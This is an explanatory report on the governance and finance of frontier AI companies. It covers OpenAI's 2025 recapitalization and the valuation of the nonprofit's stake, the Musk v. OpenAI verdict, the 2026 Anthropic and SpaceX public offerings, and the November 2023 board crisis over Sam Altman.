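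Meanwhile OpenAI had accepted a deadline for recapitalizing. Under the agreement it signed on March 31, 2025, SoftBank would make a second payment of up to $30 billion if OpenAI recapitalized by the end of the year, or in some circumstances by early 2026. Otherwise the payment would be $10 billion.

On May 5, OpenAI dropped the most disputed part of its plan and announced that the nonprofit would keep control, though it still planned to remove the caps on investors' returns. OpenAI (2025) attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says more bluntly that it followed "engagement and prompting" by the attorneys general.

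OpenAI also had to settle with Microsoft, which reportedly had a claim on roughly 49% of the profits, according to The Decoder. The two companies signed a non-binding memorandum in September while negotiating the cloud and licensing terms described earlier. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, announced in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (Taylor, 2025) that the nonprofit's stake would exceed $100 billion.

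The attorneys general could have gone to court to stop the deal. In Delaware, the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. Jennings hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to analyze the deal. She wanted to put safety ahead of shareholders' profits, keep the nonprofit in control, and get it fair treatment in money and access to technology.

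Neither the Delaware nor the California attorney general certified the price. Delaware issued a "Statement of No Objection". In the *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), California's attorney general agreed not to object, relying on OpenAI's own representation that the deal was fair or reasonable to the nonprofit in financial terms. California's agreement not to object depends on OpenAI having disclosed all material facts.

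The two sides signed the California memorandum on October 27, and OpenAI completed the recapitalization the next day. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists the ownership stakes at closing. The values below are based on the $500 billion valuation at the time.

| Holder | Share of the company | Value |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation (the renamed nonprofit) | 26% | $130 billion |
| Microsoft | About 27% | $135 billion |
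| Current and former employees and other investors | 47% | $235 billion |

SoftBank paid its remaining $22.5 billion on December 26, which raised its stake in OpenAI to about 11%, according to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025).

### What the 26% replaced

Before the recapitalization, the nonprofit had two financial claims on the business. One was a capped stake, received in 2019 in exchange for assets it transferred to the for-profit arm. The other was the residual claim, a right to everything left after investors and employees reached their caps.

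Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, cites the financial columnist Matt Levine's estimate that the old caps added up to about $272 billion. Suppose holders of capped claims collect the first $272 billion that OpenAI ever pays its owners, and the nonprofit collects the rest. If OpenAI pays its owners *V* in total, the nonprofit's old claim pays *V* − $272 billion (or nothing, if *V* is smaller), and its new shares pay 0.26*V*. This leaves out any later dilution of the new shares and the nonprofit's own capped stake, which would make its old position somewhat better.

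If every cap rose by the reported 20% a year, the combined total would grow from $272 billion to about $1.68 trillion in ten years.

| Total paid to owners | New 26% stake | Old residual claim, caps fixed | Old residual claim, caps raised for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 billion (modest) | $65 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| $500 billion | $130 billion | $228 billion | Nothing |
| $5 trillion (very large) | $1.3 trillion | $4.73 trillion | $3.32 trillion |

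With fixed caps, the Foundation does better under the new terms if OpenAI pays out less than $368 billion in total. With caps raised for ten years, the break-even point is about $2.3 trillion.

We can't tell from a $500 billion valuation which of these outcomes investors expected. If OpenAI were certain to pay out $500 billion, the residual claim with fixed caps would be worth $228 billion. If OpenAI instead had a 10% chance of paying out $5 trillion and would otherwise pay nothing, its expected payout would still be $500 billion, but the residual claim would be worth $473 billion. With the higher caps, the claim would be worth nothing in the first case and $332 billion in the second. An adviser could therefore defend almost any price for the charity's claim by choosing suitable assumptions about extreme success.

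Refusing the deal alone would not have preserved the nonprofit's old claim. Under the old structure, new investors would have received their own capped claims, which would have been paid before the nonprofit received what was left. If OpenAI had raised the $122 billion of its early 2026 round with tenfold caps, for example, investors would have had claims to up to another $1.2 trillion ahead of the nonprofit.

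Musk's February 2025 offer to buy the nonprofit for $97.4 billion is another rough benchmark. It equaled about 37% of the $260 billion pre-money valuation that SoftBank accepted the following month, more than the 26% the Foundation received. However, Musk was also bidding for control, which the Foundation kept. OpenAI's lawyers called the offer a sham by a competitor, and a rival may base its bid as much on what it would gain from disrupting OpenAI as on what the assets are worth.

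### The 15-year warrant

The Foundation also received a warrant meant to restore some of the upside it had given up. The warrant pays out if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which requires growth of about 16.6% a year. The further the price is above that target when the warrant expires, the more shares the Foundation receives. OpenAI's public description does not include the number of shares or the exact formula.

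The following example therefore rests on assumptions. Suppose OpenAI had 1 billion shares worth $500 each at closing, the target price is $5,000, and the warrant covers 100 million shares. Suppose also that the Foundation pays no cash and receives only enough shares to equal its gain. If *N* is the number of shares covered, *K* the target price and *P* the price at expiration, the Foundation receives

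*N* × (*P* − *K*) / *P*

shares when *P* is above *K*, and none otherwise.

| Share price after 15 years | Shares received | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $4,900 | None | Nothing |
| $7,500 | 33.3 million | $250 billion |
| $10,000 | 50 million | $500 billion |

At $10,000 a share, the company would be worth about $10 trillion. Without dilution, the Foundation's 26% would be worth $2.6 trillion, and the warrant would bring the total to $3.1 trillion. The old residual claim would have paid $5.8 trillion even if OpenAI had raised the caps by 20% a year for all 15 years. To close that gap, the warrant would have to cover more than 600 million shares instead of the assumed 100 million.

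A tenfold rise in the share price is also harder to reach than a tenfold rise in the company's valuation, because each dollar of new investment adds a dollar to the valuation. Between October 2025 and March 2026, OpenAI's valuation rose 70%, from $500 billion to $852 billion. But $122 billion of the increase was new cash, so the share price rose by 46% at most.

According to OpenAI's description, the Foundation would get nothing from the warrant if the share price rose twelvefold by the eighth year but fell to eight times its starting level by the fifteenth. A buyer of the company might want to cancel the warrant early, and the published terms do not include a method for pricing it in that case.

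### Was the charity underpaid?

Mowshowitz calls the recapitalization a theft of more than $250 billion from the nonprofit and thinks a plausible case exists for over $500 billion. The larger figure is possible only if investors had greatly undervalued OpenAI. At the company's $500 billion valuation, the nonprofit could have lost at most $370 billion, because it kept shares worth $130 billion. A loss of $250 billion is possible at that valuation, but only if most of OpenAI's value came from a small chance of enormous success.

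OpenAI's leaders had described the company in those terms. Greg Brockman once wrote that success would create "orders of magnitude more value than any existing company", and that all but a fraction of it would go back to the world. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that Mowshowitz quotes, used such statements to argue that humanity had voluntarily given up tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI can't easily defend Brockman's forecast while also maintaining that a claim on nearly all of that value was worth a quarter of the company.

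Mowshowitz also doubts that OpenAI had to lift the caps on money it had already received. He concedes that new investors might refuse caps, but earlier ones had agreed to theirs. He finds it absurd that people who invested at a valuation below $200 billion would demand refunds once the company was worth $500 billion. His objection is strong for venture funds and employees, because it is hard to see what they gave up in exchange. It is weaker for Microsoft, which exchanged its reported 49% profit claim for a smaller, uncapped stake and gave up its exclusive cloud rights.

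OpenAI's best defense is that the nonprofit can now spend money. Under the old structure, the nonprofit's residual claim paid nothing until holders of capped claims had been paid in full, which could have taken decades. In *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), OpenAI's chair wrote that the nonprofit now had a path to major resources "before AGI arrives". He announced an initial $25 billion commitment to health research and to technical work to make society more resilient to AI. A buyer can value shares in a private company far more easily than a claim on profits above a cap, though the shares are less liquid than cash.

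The May 2025 reversal also reduced the compensation that the nonprofit could fairly ask for, since under OpenAI's first plan the company would also have owed it for giving up control. According to Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics, that plan would also have separated the nonprofit entirely from the company and given it charitable work with no explicit connection to AI safety or security. Mowshowitz considers the final control terms about as good as anyone could hope for once OpenAI had decided to become a PBC. He thinks they matter more than the money if they last.

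Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), arguing that the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the for-profit business. The closest it came was in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman, but the board reversed that decision within days.

The recapitalization made fundraising easier, since SoftBank paid in full and OpenAI raised $122 billion within five months. At the November 2026 valuation of $1.25 trillion, the Foundation's diluted stake was worth roughly $260 billion, twice its value at closing. However, the Foundation's residual claim would also have become more valuable as the company's prospects improved, so this gain does not show that a 26% stake was a fair price for that claim.

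The price looks reasonable if OpenAI was going to become an ordinary technology giant, but low if it had a real chance of becoming many times larger than any existing company. A charity whose purpose is to prepare for AGI should have given that second possibility a lot of weight.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk filed his federal lawsuit in August 2024, four years after his last contribution, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust by abandoning OpenAI's founding mission and of unjustly enriching themselves, and he accused Microsoft of helping them. Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reports that, besides the damages and the end of the for-profit structure, he wanted the court to remove Altman from OpenAI's board.

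According to The Decoder (2026), OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk had attached no conditions to his donations and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. They also argued that he had sued too late. To win on that point, OpenAI had to show that the harm Musk alleged happened before a cut-off date, which The American Bazaar lists as August 5, 2021 for the first claim, August 5, 2022 for the second and November 14, 2021 for the third.

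After three weeks of testimony in Oakland, California, the jurors answered only the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). They unanimously found that Musk's charitable trust and unjust enrichment claims were filed too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the case, saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding, according to Michigan Public (2026).

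Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He wrote that the only question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen the charity. Fortune reported that the judge suggested the appeal might be difficult. Appeals courts rarely overturn a finding of fact supported by substantial evidence, so Musk's best chance is probably to show that the judge applied the wrong legal test for when the time limit for suing began.

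The case decided very little about promises to donors. The jury did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created an enforceable trust or whether OpenAI's founders had broken their promises. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, it also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped or whether Musk's attempts to hire away OpenAI's staff should count against him. Nor did it decide whether 26% was a fair price for the nonprofit's old claim.

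OpenAI created its for-profit arm openly in 2019, and a donor who objects to a change like that can lose the right to sue while waiting to see how it turns out. A donor who cares about a condition should put it in a signed gift agreement that names who can enforce it. Musk had also asked California to let him sue on the state's behalf, but the attorney general's office refused in April 2025.

### A checklist for changed terms

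Anyone judging a change like OpenAI's, whether as an investor, donor or regulator, can begin with four questions.

| Question | What to find out | OpenAI in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to consent? | Every party that could block the change, and what each received for agreeing | The nonprofit's board voted unanimously and Microsoft signed new terms. Two attorneys general agreed not to object |
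| Who values the rights being given up? | Whom the adviser works for, whether the fee depends on closing, and what value the adviser gave to extreme outcomes | The board and Delaware each had financial advisers. Neither state's published terms put a figure on the old claim |
| Who is conflicted? | What each decision-maker owns or controls before and after | All but one of the nonprofit's directors also joined the new company's board |
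| Who can enforce the new terms? | Who can sue, in which court, and who can cancel the agreement | California can sue in San Francisco, and neither side can end the memorandum alone. It gives donors and the public no rights |

OpenAI agreed to give directors who serve on both boards annual training on their separate duties. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training, so the directors will learn how to handle conflicts between those duties partly from an employee of the business they are meant to oversee.

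California must act quickly to enforce the terms. The Foundation must give the attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a reduction in the Foundation's special voting rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The state can hire experts to review the change at the Foundation's expense but cannot veto it. The Foundation's board decides whether to give up the special shares that give the Foundation control, and an attorney general who disagreed would have about three weeks to ask a judge to block the decision.

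## Selling shares to the public

In an initial public offering (IPO), a company sells shares to anyone with a brokerage account, rather than choosing its investors as it does in a private funding round. It also lists the shares on a stock exchange, where owners can resell them without asking permission. SpaceX, which had bought Elon Musk's xAI a few months earlier, listed in June 2026, and Anthropic followed in November. Each offering was the largest in history at the time.

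### The steps of a listing

To sell shares to the American public, a company files a registration statement with the SEC, the main part of which is the prospectus. The company can submit a first draft confidentially, which lets it answer the SEC's questions, or drop the plan, before rivals see its accounts. When Anthropic (2026) announced its draft in June, it said only that it now had "the option to go public" and that it had not set a price or a number of shares.

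| Date in 2026 | Step | What outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|
| June 1 | Confidential draft | Anthropic might list |
| October 26 | Public filing | Accounts for the first half of the year, risks and voting arrangements, with the price still blank |
| November 2 | First amendment | Third-quarter results |
| November 10 | Second amendment | 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 |
| November 17 | Third amendment | Nasdaq had approved the listing |
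| November 18 | Pricing | 980 million shares at $83 |
| November 19 | First trading | What other investors would pay |
| November 20 | Closing | The final amount raised |

According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a company must publish its registration statement and every confidential draft at least 15 days before its roadshow, the meetings at which managers pitch the shares to large investors. Anthropic published its price range on the fifteenth day. Investors can compare the drafts to see what a company changed during the SEC's review. The SEC checks the disclosure but does not judge whether the shares are worth buying, and Anthropic warns on the cover of its prospectus that claiming otherwise is a criminal offense.

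The price range is only an estimate. During the roadshow, the banks running the sale (the underwriters) collect orders, and the company then agrees on a final price with them. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) cites a Reuters report that on November 9 an Anthropic representative emailed banks a version of the range with 866.7 million shares at $70 to $80, then told them the pricing figures were wrong. At the top of its published range, Anthropic's sale would have brought in $64.4 billion, but demand was strong enough for it to raise both the price and the number of shares, for a total of $81.3 billion.

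Some professional investors stayed skeptical. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) quotes Will Hobbs of the investment firm Brooks Macdonald calling the valuation "too rich for our tastes". The fund manager Ken Fisher advised thinking twice, because buyers can often find a better price long after a listing.

Anthropic (2026) also gave the underwriters 30 days to buy another 147 million shares, 15% of the offering. Underwriters typically sell such extra shares at the start, before they own them. If the price then rises, they buy the shares from the company at the offering price, less their fee. If it falls, they buy them on the market instead, which supports the price. Anthropic's underwriters bought all 147 million from the company.

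The stock closed at $88.91 on its second day, 7% above the offering price. Anthropic would have raised about $6.5 billion more if it had sold its public shares at that price, though fewer investors might have wanted them.

### New duties for the company

Under the long-standing American schedule, a listed company must publish an annual report with audited accounts, three quarterly reports with unaudited accounts, and prompt notices of certain major events. Its chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify the annual and quarterly reports. The company generally may not give important information to selected investors before everyone else, whereas a private laboratory can show different figures to different investors.

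The company also becomes liable for material misstatements in its prospectus. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a material misstatement in the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. The company can be liable even if it acted in good faith, but directors and underwriters can escape liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, which gives them a strong reason to check the company's claims.

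Suppose a laboratory sells shares at $83 and the price falls to $60 when investors learn that the prospectus overstated its revenue. An investor who bought at $83 can claim up to $23 a share, and so can one who later paid $90, because damages exclude anything paid above the offering price. The company can reduce the damages by proving that something else caused part of the fall. If all 1.127 billion shares in an offering the size of Anthropic's qualified, the claims could reach $26 billion.

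Buyers suing under Section 11 must also show that their shares came from the registered offering. This becomes difficult once employees and early investors start selling their older shares on the same exchange. The suppliers that bought Anthropic stock privately cannot use Section 11 for those shares, since Anthropic did not register that sale. They would have to sue under Rule 10b-5 and prove intent or recklessness.

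### What Anthropic raised and what it was worth

Anthropic's public sale brought in $81.3 billion before the extra shares and $93.5 billion with them. The seven suppliers' private purchase added $26 billion, for a total of $119.5 billion. About $2 billion of that went to existing shareholders who sold stock. Anthropic estimated it would keep about $117 billion after fees and expenses, Zinner reports. Figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $81.34 Billion Offering Price Trails SpaceX’s Gross Proceeds* (2026) imply that the underwriters' fee was about 0.7%, which is small for such a large sale.

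The company's implied value depends on which shares an investor counts. The prospectus showed about 13.22 billion shares outstanding after the offering and the private sale, and the underwriters' option raised that to 13.37 billion. Employees also hold options to buy 1.77 billion shares and stock units for 1.03 billion more. Amazon's remaining convertible notes can be converted into another 1.55 billion.

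| Shares counted | Number | Value at $83 |
|---|---|---|
| Outstanding after the offering | 13.37 billion | $1.11 trillion |
| Plus employees' options and stock units | 16.17 billion | $1.34 trillion |
| Plus shares from Amazon's remaining notes | 17.72 billion | $1.47 trillion |
| Every further share that Cape Fear Advisors found in the prospectus | 18.1 billion | $1.50 trillion |

The press mostly reported $1.5 trillion, which Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) identifies as a fully diluted figure, meaning it includes shares the company may have to issue later. That figure somewhat overstates what the company is worth today, because employees have to pay to use their options and some will leave before earning their stock. But $1.11 trillion is too low for a buyer who plans to hold the stock for years, because an investor with 1% of the outstanding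 shares would own only about 0.74% if Anthropic issued all the additional shares.

Comparing $1.5 trillion with May's $965 billion also overstates the rise in the share price, because about $118 billion of the new figure is cash from the offering. If the May valuation used a similar share count, the price per share rose by about 43%, while the valuation rose by 55%.

### Separating cash from accounting losses

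Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Anthropic said on its roadshow page that this was more than 12 times the figure a year earlier. But growth was slowing. Mowshowitz put it at about 45% over the previous quarter, which he called "not good growth" for Anthropic. Rijo reports that Anthropic went from a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter to a $567 million loss in the third, when it had $5 billion of short-term computing costs.

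| Figure | Amount | What happened to the cash |
|---|---|---|
| Operating loss, third quarter | $0.57 billion | Some costs used cash, but a $2 billion charge for matching donations did not |
| Net loss, third quarter | $23.3 billion | Most of the loss came from revaluing convertible notes and used no cash |
| Cash flow from operations, first half | +$3.9 billion | More cash came in than went out |
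| Future commitments | About $900 billion | Anthropic has yet to pay, with $70.7 billion due within a year of September 30 |

The net loss matters least to Anthropic's ability to pay its bills, although it looks the most alarming. The commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, are much more serious. Four quarters at the third quarter's level would bring in $67.8 billion of revenue, slightly less than the $70.7 billion of commitments due in the first year, and Anthropic also has to pay its staff. It can easily afford that year with the $131.85 billion it held at the end of September and the $117 billion from the offering, about $249 billion in total.

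That cash covers 28% of the $900 billion. If the amount left after the first year came due evenly over nine years, Anthropic would owe about $92 billion a year, more than its current annual rate of revenue. EconoTimes reports another estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments beyond the $900 billion. Anthropic's plan therefore works only if its revenue keeps growing. A listing can help finance that growth for a few years but cannot guarantee it.

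### SpaceX and xAI

xAI reached the stock market inside a rocket company. SpaceX bought it in February 2026 by issuing new SpaceX shares. Press reports at the time valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. Musk controlled both companies, so those prices did not come from a bargain between independent owners.

SpaceX priced its $75 billion IPO in June, according to Law360's *Gibson Dunn, Davis Polk Launch SpaceX's Record $75B IPO*. EconoTimes calculates from SpaceX's filing that the total was about $86.25 billion, which is consistent with selling 15% more shares. Anthropic's offering was larger on both measures, at $81.3 billion and $93.5 billion.

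An investor who buys SpaceX stock for its AI business also gets several other businesses. At the merger values, $1,000 of stock included about $200 of xAI, which also owned the social network X, and $800 of rockets and satellite internet. Law360's *SpaceX Inks $60B Cursor Deal As Gibson Dunn, Kirkland Lead* reports that, days after listing, SpaceX agreed to buy the maker of the AI coding assistant Cursor for about $60 billion in stock. The deal increased the AI part of the business but diluted investors who had just bought shares.

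The mixture may soon change again. SpaceX and Tesla, the car maker Musk also runs, have each formed a special committee of directors to consider a closer relationship, according to Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger*. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes an effort to agree by the end of the year on a merger that would create a company worth over $3.3 trillion. If xAI and Cursor were still worth $310 billion together, they would make up about 9% of it. Anthropic's business is almost entirely AI, so its stock is much closer to what such an investor wants, but it also exposes them to one laboratory's mistakes.

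Musk holds 84% of SpaceX's votes through shares with extra voting power. If SpaceX merged with Tesla, Parekh estimates that he could have about 74% of the combined company's votes, enough to win even a vote requiring a two-thirds majority. Anthropic's founders have a much narrower majority, and a separate trust elects most of its board. SpaceX's public shareholders have no comparable protection. Legal experts quoted in The Business Times' *Elon Musk’s next move may be a megamerger of SpaceX and Tesla* (2026) thought objecting shareholders could do little to stop a merger.

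SpaceX also limits how its shareholders can sue. It sends disputes to the Texas Business Court and to arbitration, which has no public trial, and prohibits investor class actions. Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* calls the arrangement untested and reports that lawyers expect court challenges.

The ban on class actions could make the right to sue worthless for small investors. Suppose a false statement costs each of 100,000 shareholders $5,000, and proving the case costs $1 million in lawyers' and experts' fees. Together they have a $500 million claim, which easily justifies the cost, but none of them would spend $1 million to recover $5,000. The ban could also hurt SpaceX if thousands of shareholders filed separately, because it might have to take part in an unmanageable number of arbitrations.

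### What public shareholders can still do

A "controlled company" is one in which a single person, group or company holds more than half of the votes for directors. Nasdaq exempts such a company from having a majority of independent directors and fully independent pay and nominating committees, but still requires an independent audit committee. Anthropic qualifies because its founders hold 50.1% of the votes, even though those votes elect only three of the seven directors. Anthropic may therefore use these exemptions, but a buyer has to read further into the prospectus to find out whether it does.

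Public holders of Anthropic's Class A shares cannot win an ordinary vote against the founders, but they keep several other rights.

| Right | What the holder needs | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | A buyer at the market price | The price may fall before the holder can react |
| Sue over the prospectus | A material misstatement and shares from the offering | Damages count no more than $83 a share |
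| Sue directors for neglecting their duty to balance interests | Shares worth $2 million, held alone or with others | Informed and disinterested directors are well protected |
| Inspect records | A proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing | Delaware mostly limits this to formal documents, such as board minutes |
| Propose a resolution | $25,000 of voting stock held for a year, or less held for longer | Most resolutions are advisory, and the founders can defeat them |
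| Vote as a separate class | A charter change that would harm Class A's special rights | Courts interpret this right narrowly |

A group of ordinary investors could pool $2 million of stock, which is about 24,100 shares at $83 each. Inspecting the company's records could help them decide whether to sue. They might see a safety report that managers gave to the board, but probably not test results that managers kept to themselves.

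The thresholds for resolutions date from 2020 and may be out of date, since the SEC has considered changing the rules. Under the 2020 thresholds, nobody who first bought Anthropic stock in the IPO can propose a resolution before November 2027. Even a defeated resolution can embarrass managers if holders of most of the public shares vote for it.

The class vote is the only one of these rights that lets public holders block a decision the founders want. The founders' special share does not count in that vote, but their ordinary Class A shares do. In a merger, a holder who must give up shares for cash can usually ask a Delaware court to determine the shares' fair value, which may raise the payment but does not stop the deal.

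### Safety commitments under a daily share price

The main argument that listing weakens safety is that investors will punish a laboratory for delaying a product. Since public shareholders cannot replace Anthropic's managers, they would have to apply pressure mostly through the share price. Employees would feel this strongly because they hold so much equity. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) calculates that their options and stock units averaged $43.9 million per worker at the offering price, before subtracting the cost of exercising the options. A delay that cut the share price by 10% would reduce the value of these holdings by about $23 billion, which could turn employees against the trust if the trust had asked for the delay.

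Research on other companies gives some support to the worry that going public could weaken safety research. *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Shai Bernstein, 2015) compared companies that completed an IPO with companies that filed for one but withdrew. It used stock market swings during the filing period to separate the effect of listing from differences between the companies. After listing, the quality of companies' own inventions declined and skilled inventors left, though the companies also hired new inventors and bought technology from outside. The study measured innovation through patents, which are a poor measure of safety research, but inventions and safety research can both take years to pay off.

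Anthropic offers more direct evidence for the argument that disclosure strengthens safety. Its listing made public the trust and founder agreements that outsiders had been requesting. It also increased the company's legal liability for false claims about safety. If a prospectus falsely says that a laboratory tests every model before release, investors can sue once the truth comes out and lowers the share price.

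Securities law protects people who buy shares. A danger to outsiders may affect the share price too little for the law to require disclosure, and a company can often stay silent about a subject as long as its other statements aren't misleading. Disclosure also helps only when someone acts on it. Anthropic's public shareholders can sell their shares or sue, but they can't order the company to delay a model.

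Listing is documented to increase disclosure, but the harm to safety is so far mostly a prediction. This comparison favors listing partly because disclosure starts at once, while a change in research priorities could take years to notice. The risk to safety will be greatest if Anthropic's revenue falls behind its commitments and it needs to sell more stock, because a low share price would then make every delay more expensive.

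### Why OpenAI is waiting

OpenAI's reported reasons for staying private changed during 2026. In June, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) relayed reports that Sam Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. According to *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026), finance chief Sarah Friar told staff in August that OpenAI would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up.

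In September, Altman ruled out taking OpenAI public in 2026 and gave safety as the reason. According to *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026), he said the company had a lot to do to meet "what is going to be required for safety and alignment", including working out how the industry and governments could cooperate. He called it an "ill-advised moment to go public", and *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) notes that he did not blame the markets.

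The safety explanation is plausible, since a company that expects to delay products may prefer to do so without a daily share price. But OpenAI also had financial reasons to wait. By August, its losses were widening and Anthropic had overtaken it in revenue, and a public filing would have let investors compare the two companies' accounts in detail. The valuation Altman reportedly wanted is no longer an obstacle, because private investors bought shares in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

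In late November, Parekh still expected OpenAI to list in 2027. Anthropic began trading about five and a half months after submitting its confidential draft. At the same pace, OpenAI would have to submit a draft by mid-July 2027 to list that year.

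## Testing whether control rights hold under financial pressure

Charters and contracts give some directors and committees the formal right to stop a frontier laboratory from doing something profitable. The directors elected by Anthropic's trust can order the chief executive to hold back a model, and the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can halt a release. Whether they can use these rights in practice depends on how everyone else responds. For example, a board gains little by dismissing a chief executive if the staff then follow him to a competitor.

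Pressure not to use a control right can come from four sources. Staff can leave and take their knowledge with them, investors can withhold money, and suppliers can withhold computing power. Fixed spending commitments, such as Anthropic's, create pressure even if nobody makes a threat, because the company must pay whether or not it releases a product.

Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board but influenced the company through its funding. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 court documents and found that the most-cited goal inside OpenAI in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that OpenAI needed to reach that goal to justify Microsoft's next investment, of as much as $10 billion.

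A board also needs information to use its powers. OpenAI directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley learned about ChatGPT's 2022 release from screenshots on social media. McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure was meant to resist pressure from investors but depended on managers keeping the board informed, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

### Five days at OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board could dismiss the chief executive by majority vote. The directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission, and they chose their own successors, so no investor could replace them. Microsoft held 49% of the for-profit arm and could veto some major decisions, such as a merger, but the board did not consult it before dismissing Altman, the chief executive.

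Ilya Sutskever, a director and OpenAI's chief scientist, had worried about Altman's leadership for about a year. At other directors' request, he wrote a report accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026). The board relied partly on that report when it voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman, but publicly said only that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Altman later testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he had not tried to deceive the board, ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported.

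Altman's dismissal jeopardized a sale of employees' shares that was weeks from closing, according to Clark, Holmes and Victor in *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*. Thrive Capital was leading the purchase, at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. GZERO Media's *What We're Watching* put the sale at up to $1 billion of stock.

The table combines GeekWire's account with those in Engadget's *What is going on with OpenAI and Sam Altman* and Fried and Reiter's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026).

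| Day | What the board did | What others did |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday, November 16 | Told Mira Murati, the technology chief, that she would be interim chief executive | Almost nobody else knew |
| Friday, November 17 | Dismissed Altman at noon, announced it at once, and removed Greg Brockman from the board | Microsoft got 10 to 15 minutes' warning. Brockman and several researchers resigned |
| Saturday, November 18 | Held to its decision | Investors pressed for Altman's return. Microsoft prepared a new subsidiary that could employ his team |
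| Sunday, November 19 | Refused Altman's demand for a new board and appointed Emmett Shear as interim chief executive | Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would join it |
| Monday, November 20 | Stayed in office | About 700 of 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed too |
| Tuesday, November 21 | Agreed to reinstate Altman | Microsoft commented on candidates for the new board |

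The new board consisted of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo. D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors behind the dismissal who stayed. Altman got his job back but did not regain his board seat at first. Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the share sale was back on track.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had opposed two candidates for OpenAI's board because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. One person he suggested, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, joined the board later. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that OpenAI insiders had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them. But Microsoft's offer of jobs had just made his views much harder to ignore.

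### Why the board lost

The employees' financial interest is an obvious explanation. Investors were considering marking OpenAI's shares down to zero, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review. Microsoft estimated that hiring the whole team and matching its pay and unearned equity would cost about $25 billion, or roughly $32 million per employee.

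Microsoft's offer reduced how much employees stood to lose by carrying out a threat to resign. Suppose an employee has shares worth $10 million if OpenAI holds together and nothing if most colleagues leave. If another laboratory offers a package worth $4 million, leaving is better only if the chance that most colleagues will stay is below 40%. If Microsoft matches the $10 million, leaving is better unless the employee is certain that most colleagues will stay.

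Microsoft did not start the revolt, because employees were threatening to resign before Nadella announced the job offer. Microsoft's technology chief had already written, on the weekend of the dismissal, that a "whole horde" of them had told Altman and Brockman they would leave. The offer made those threats believable. Toner testified that it "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the mission (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*).

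The board's poor communication is a second explanation. OpenAI's managers learned of the dismissal from the public announcement, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Nadella said he could not get a clear reason for the dismissal, and called the board's handling of it "amateur city". The directors had a written report and complaints from senior managers, but published neither.

Murati's behavior is the best evidence that this silence mattered. She testified in 2026 that Altman said one thing to one person and the opposite to another, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Yet she had signed the letter demanding his return. The board could not keep her support even though she shared its complaint, so it was unlikely to persuade employees who had never heard it.

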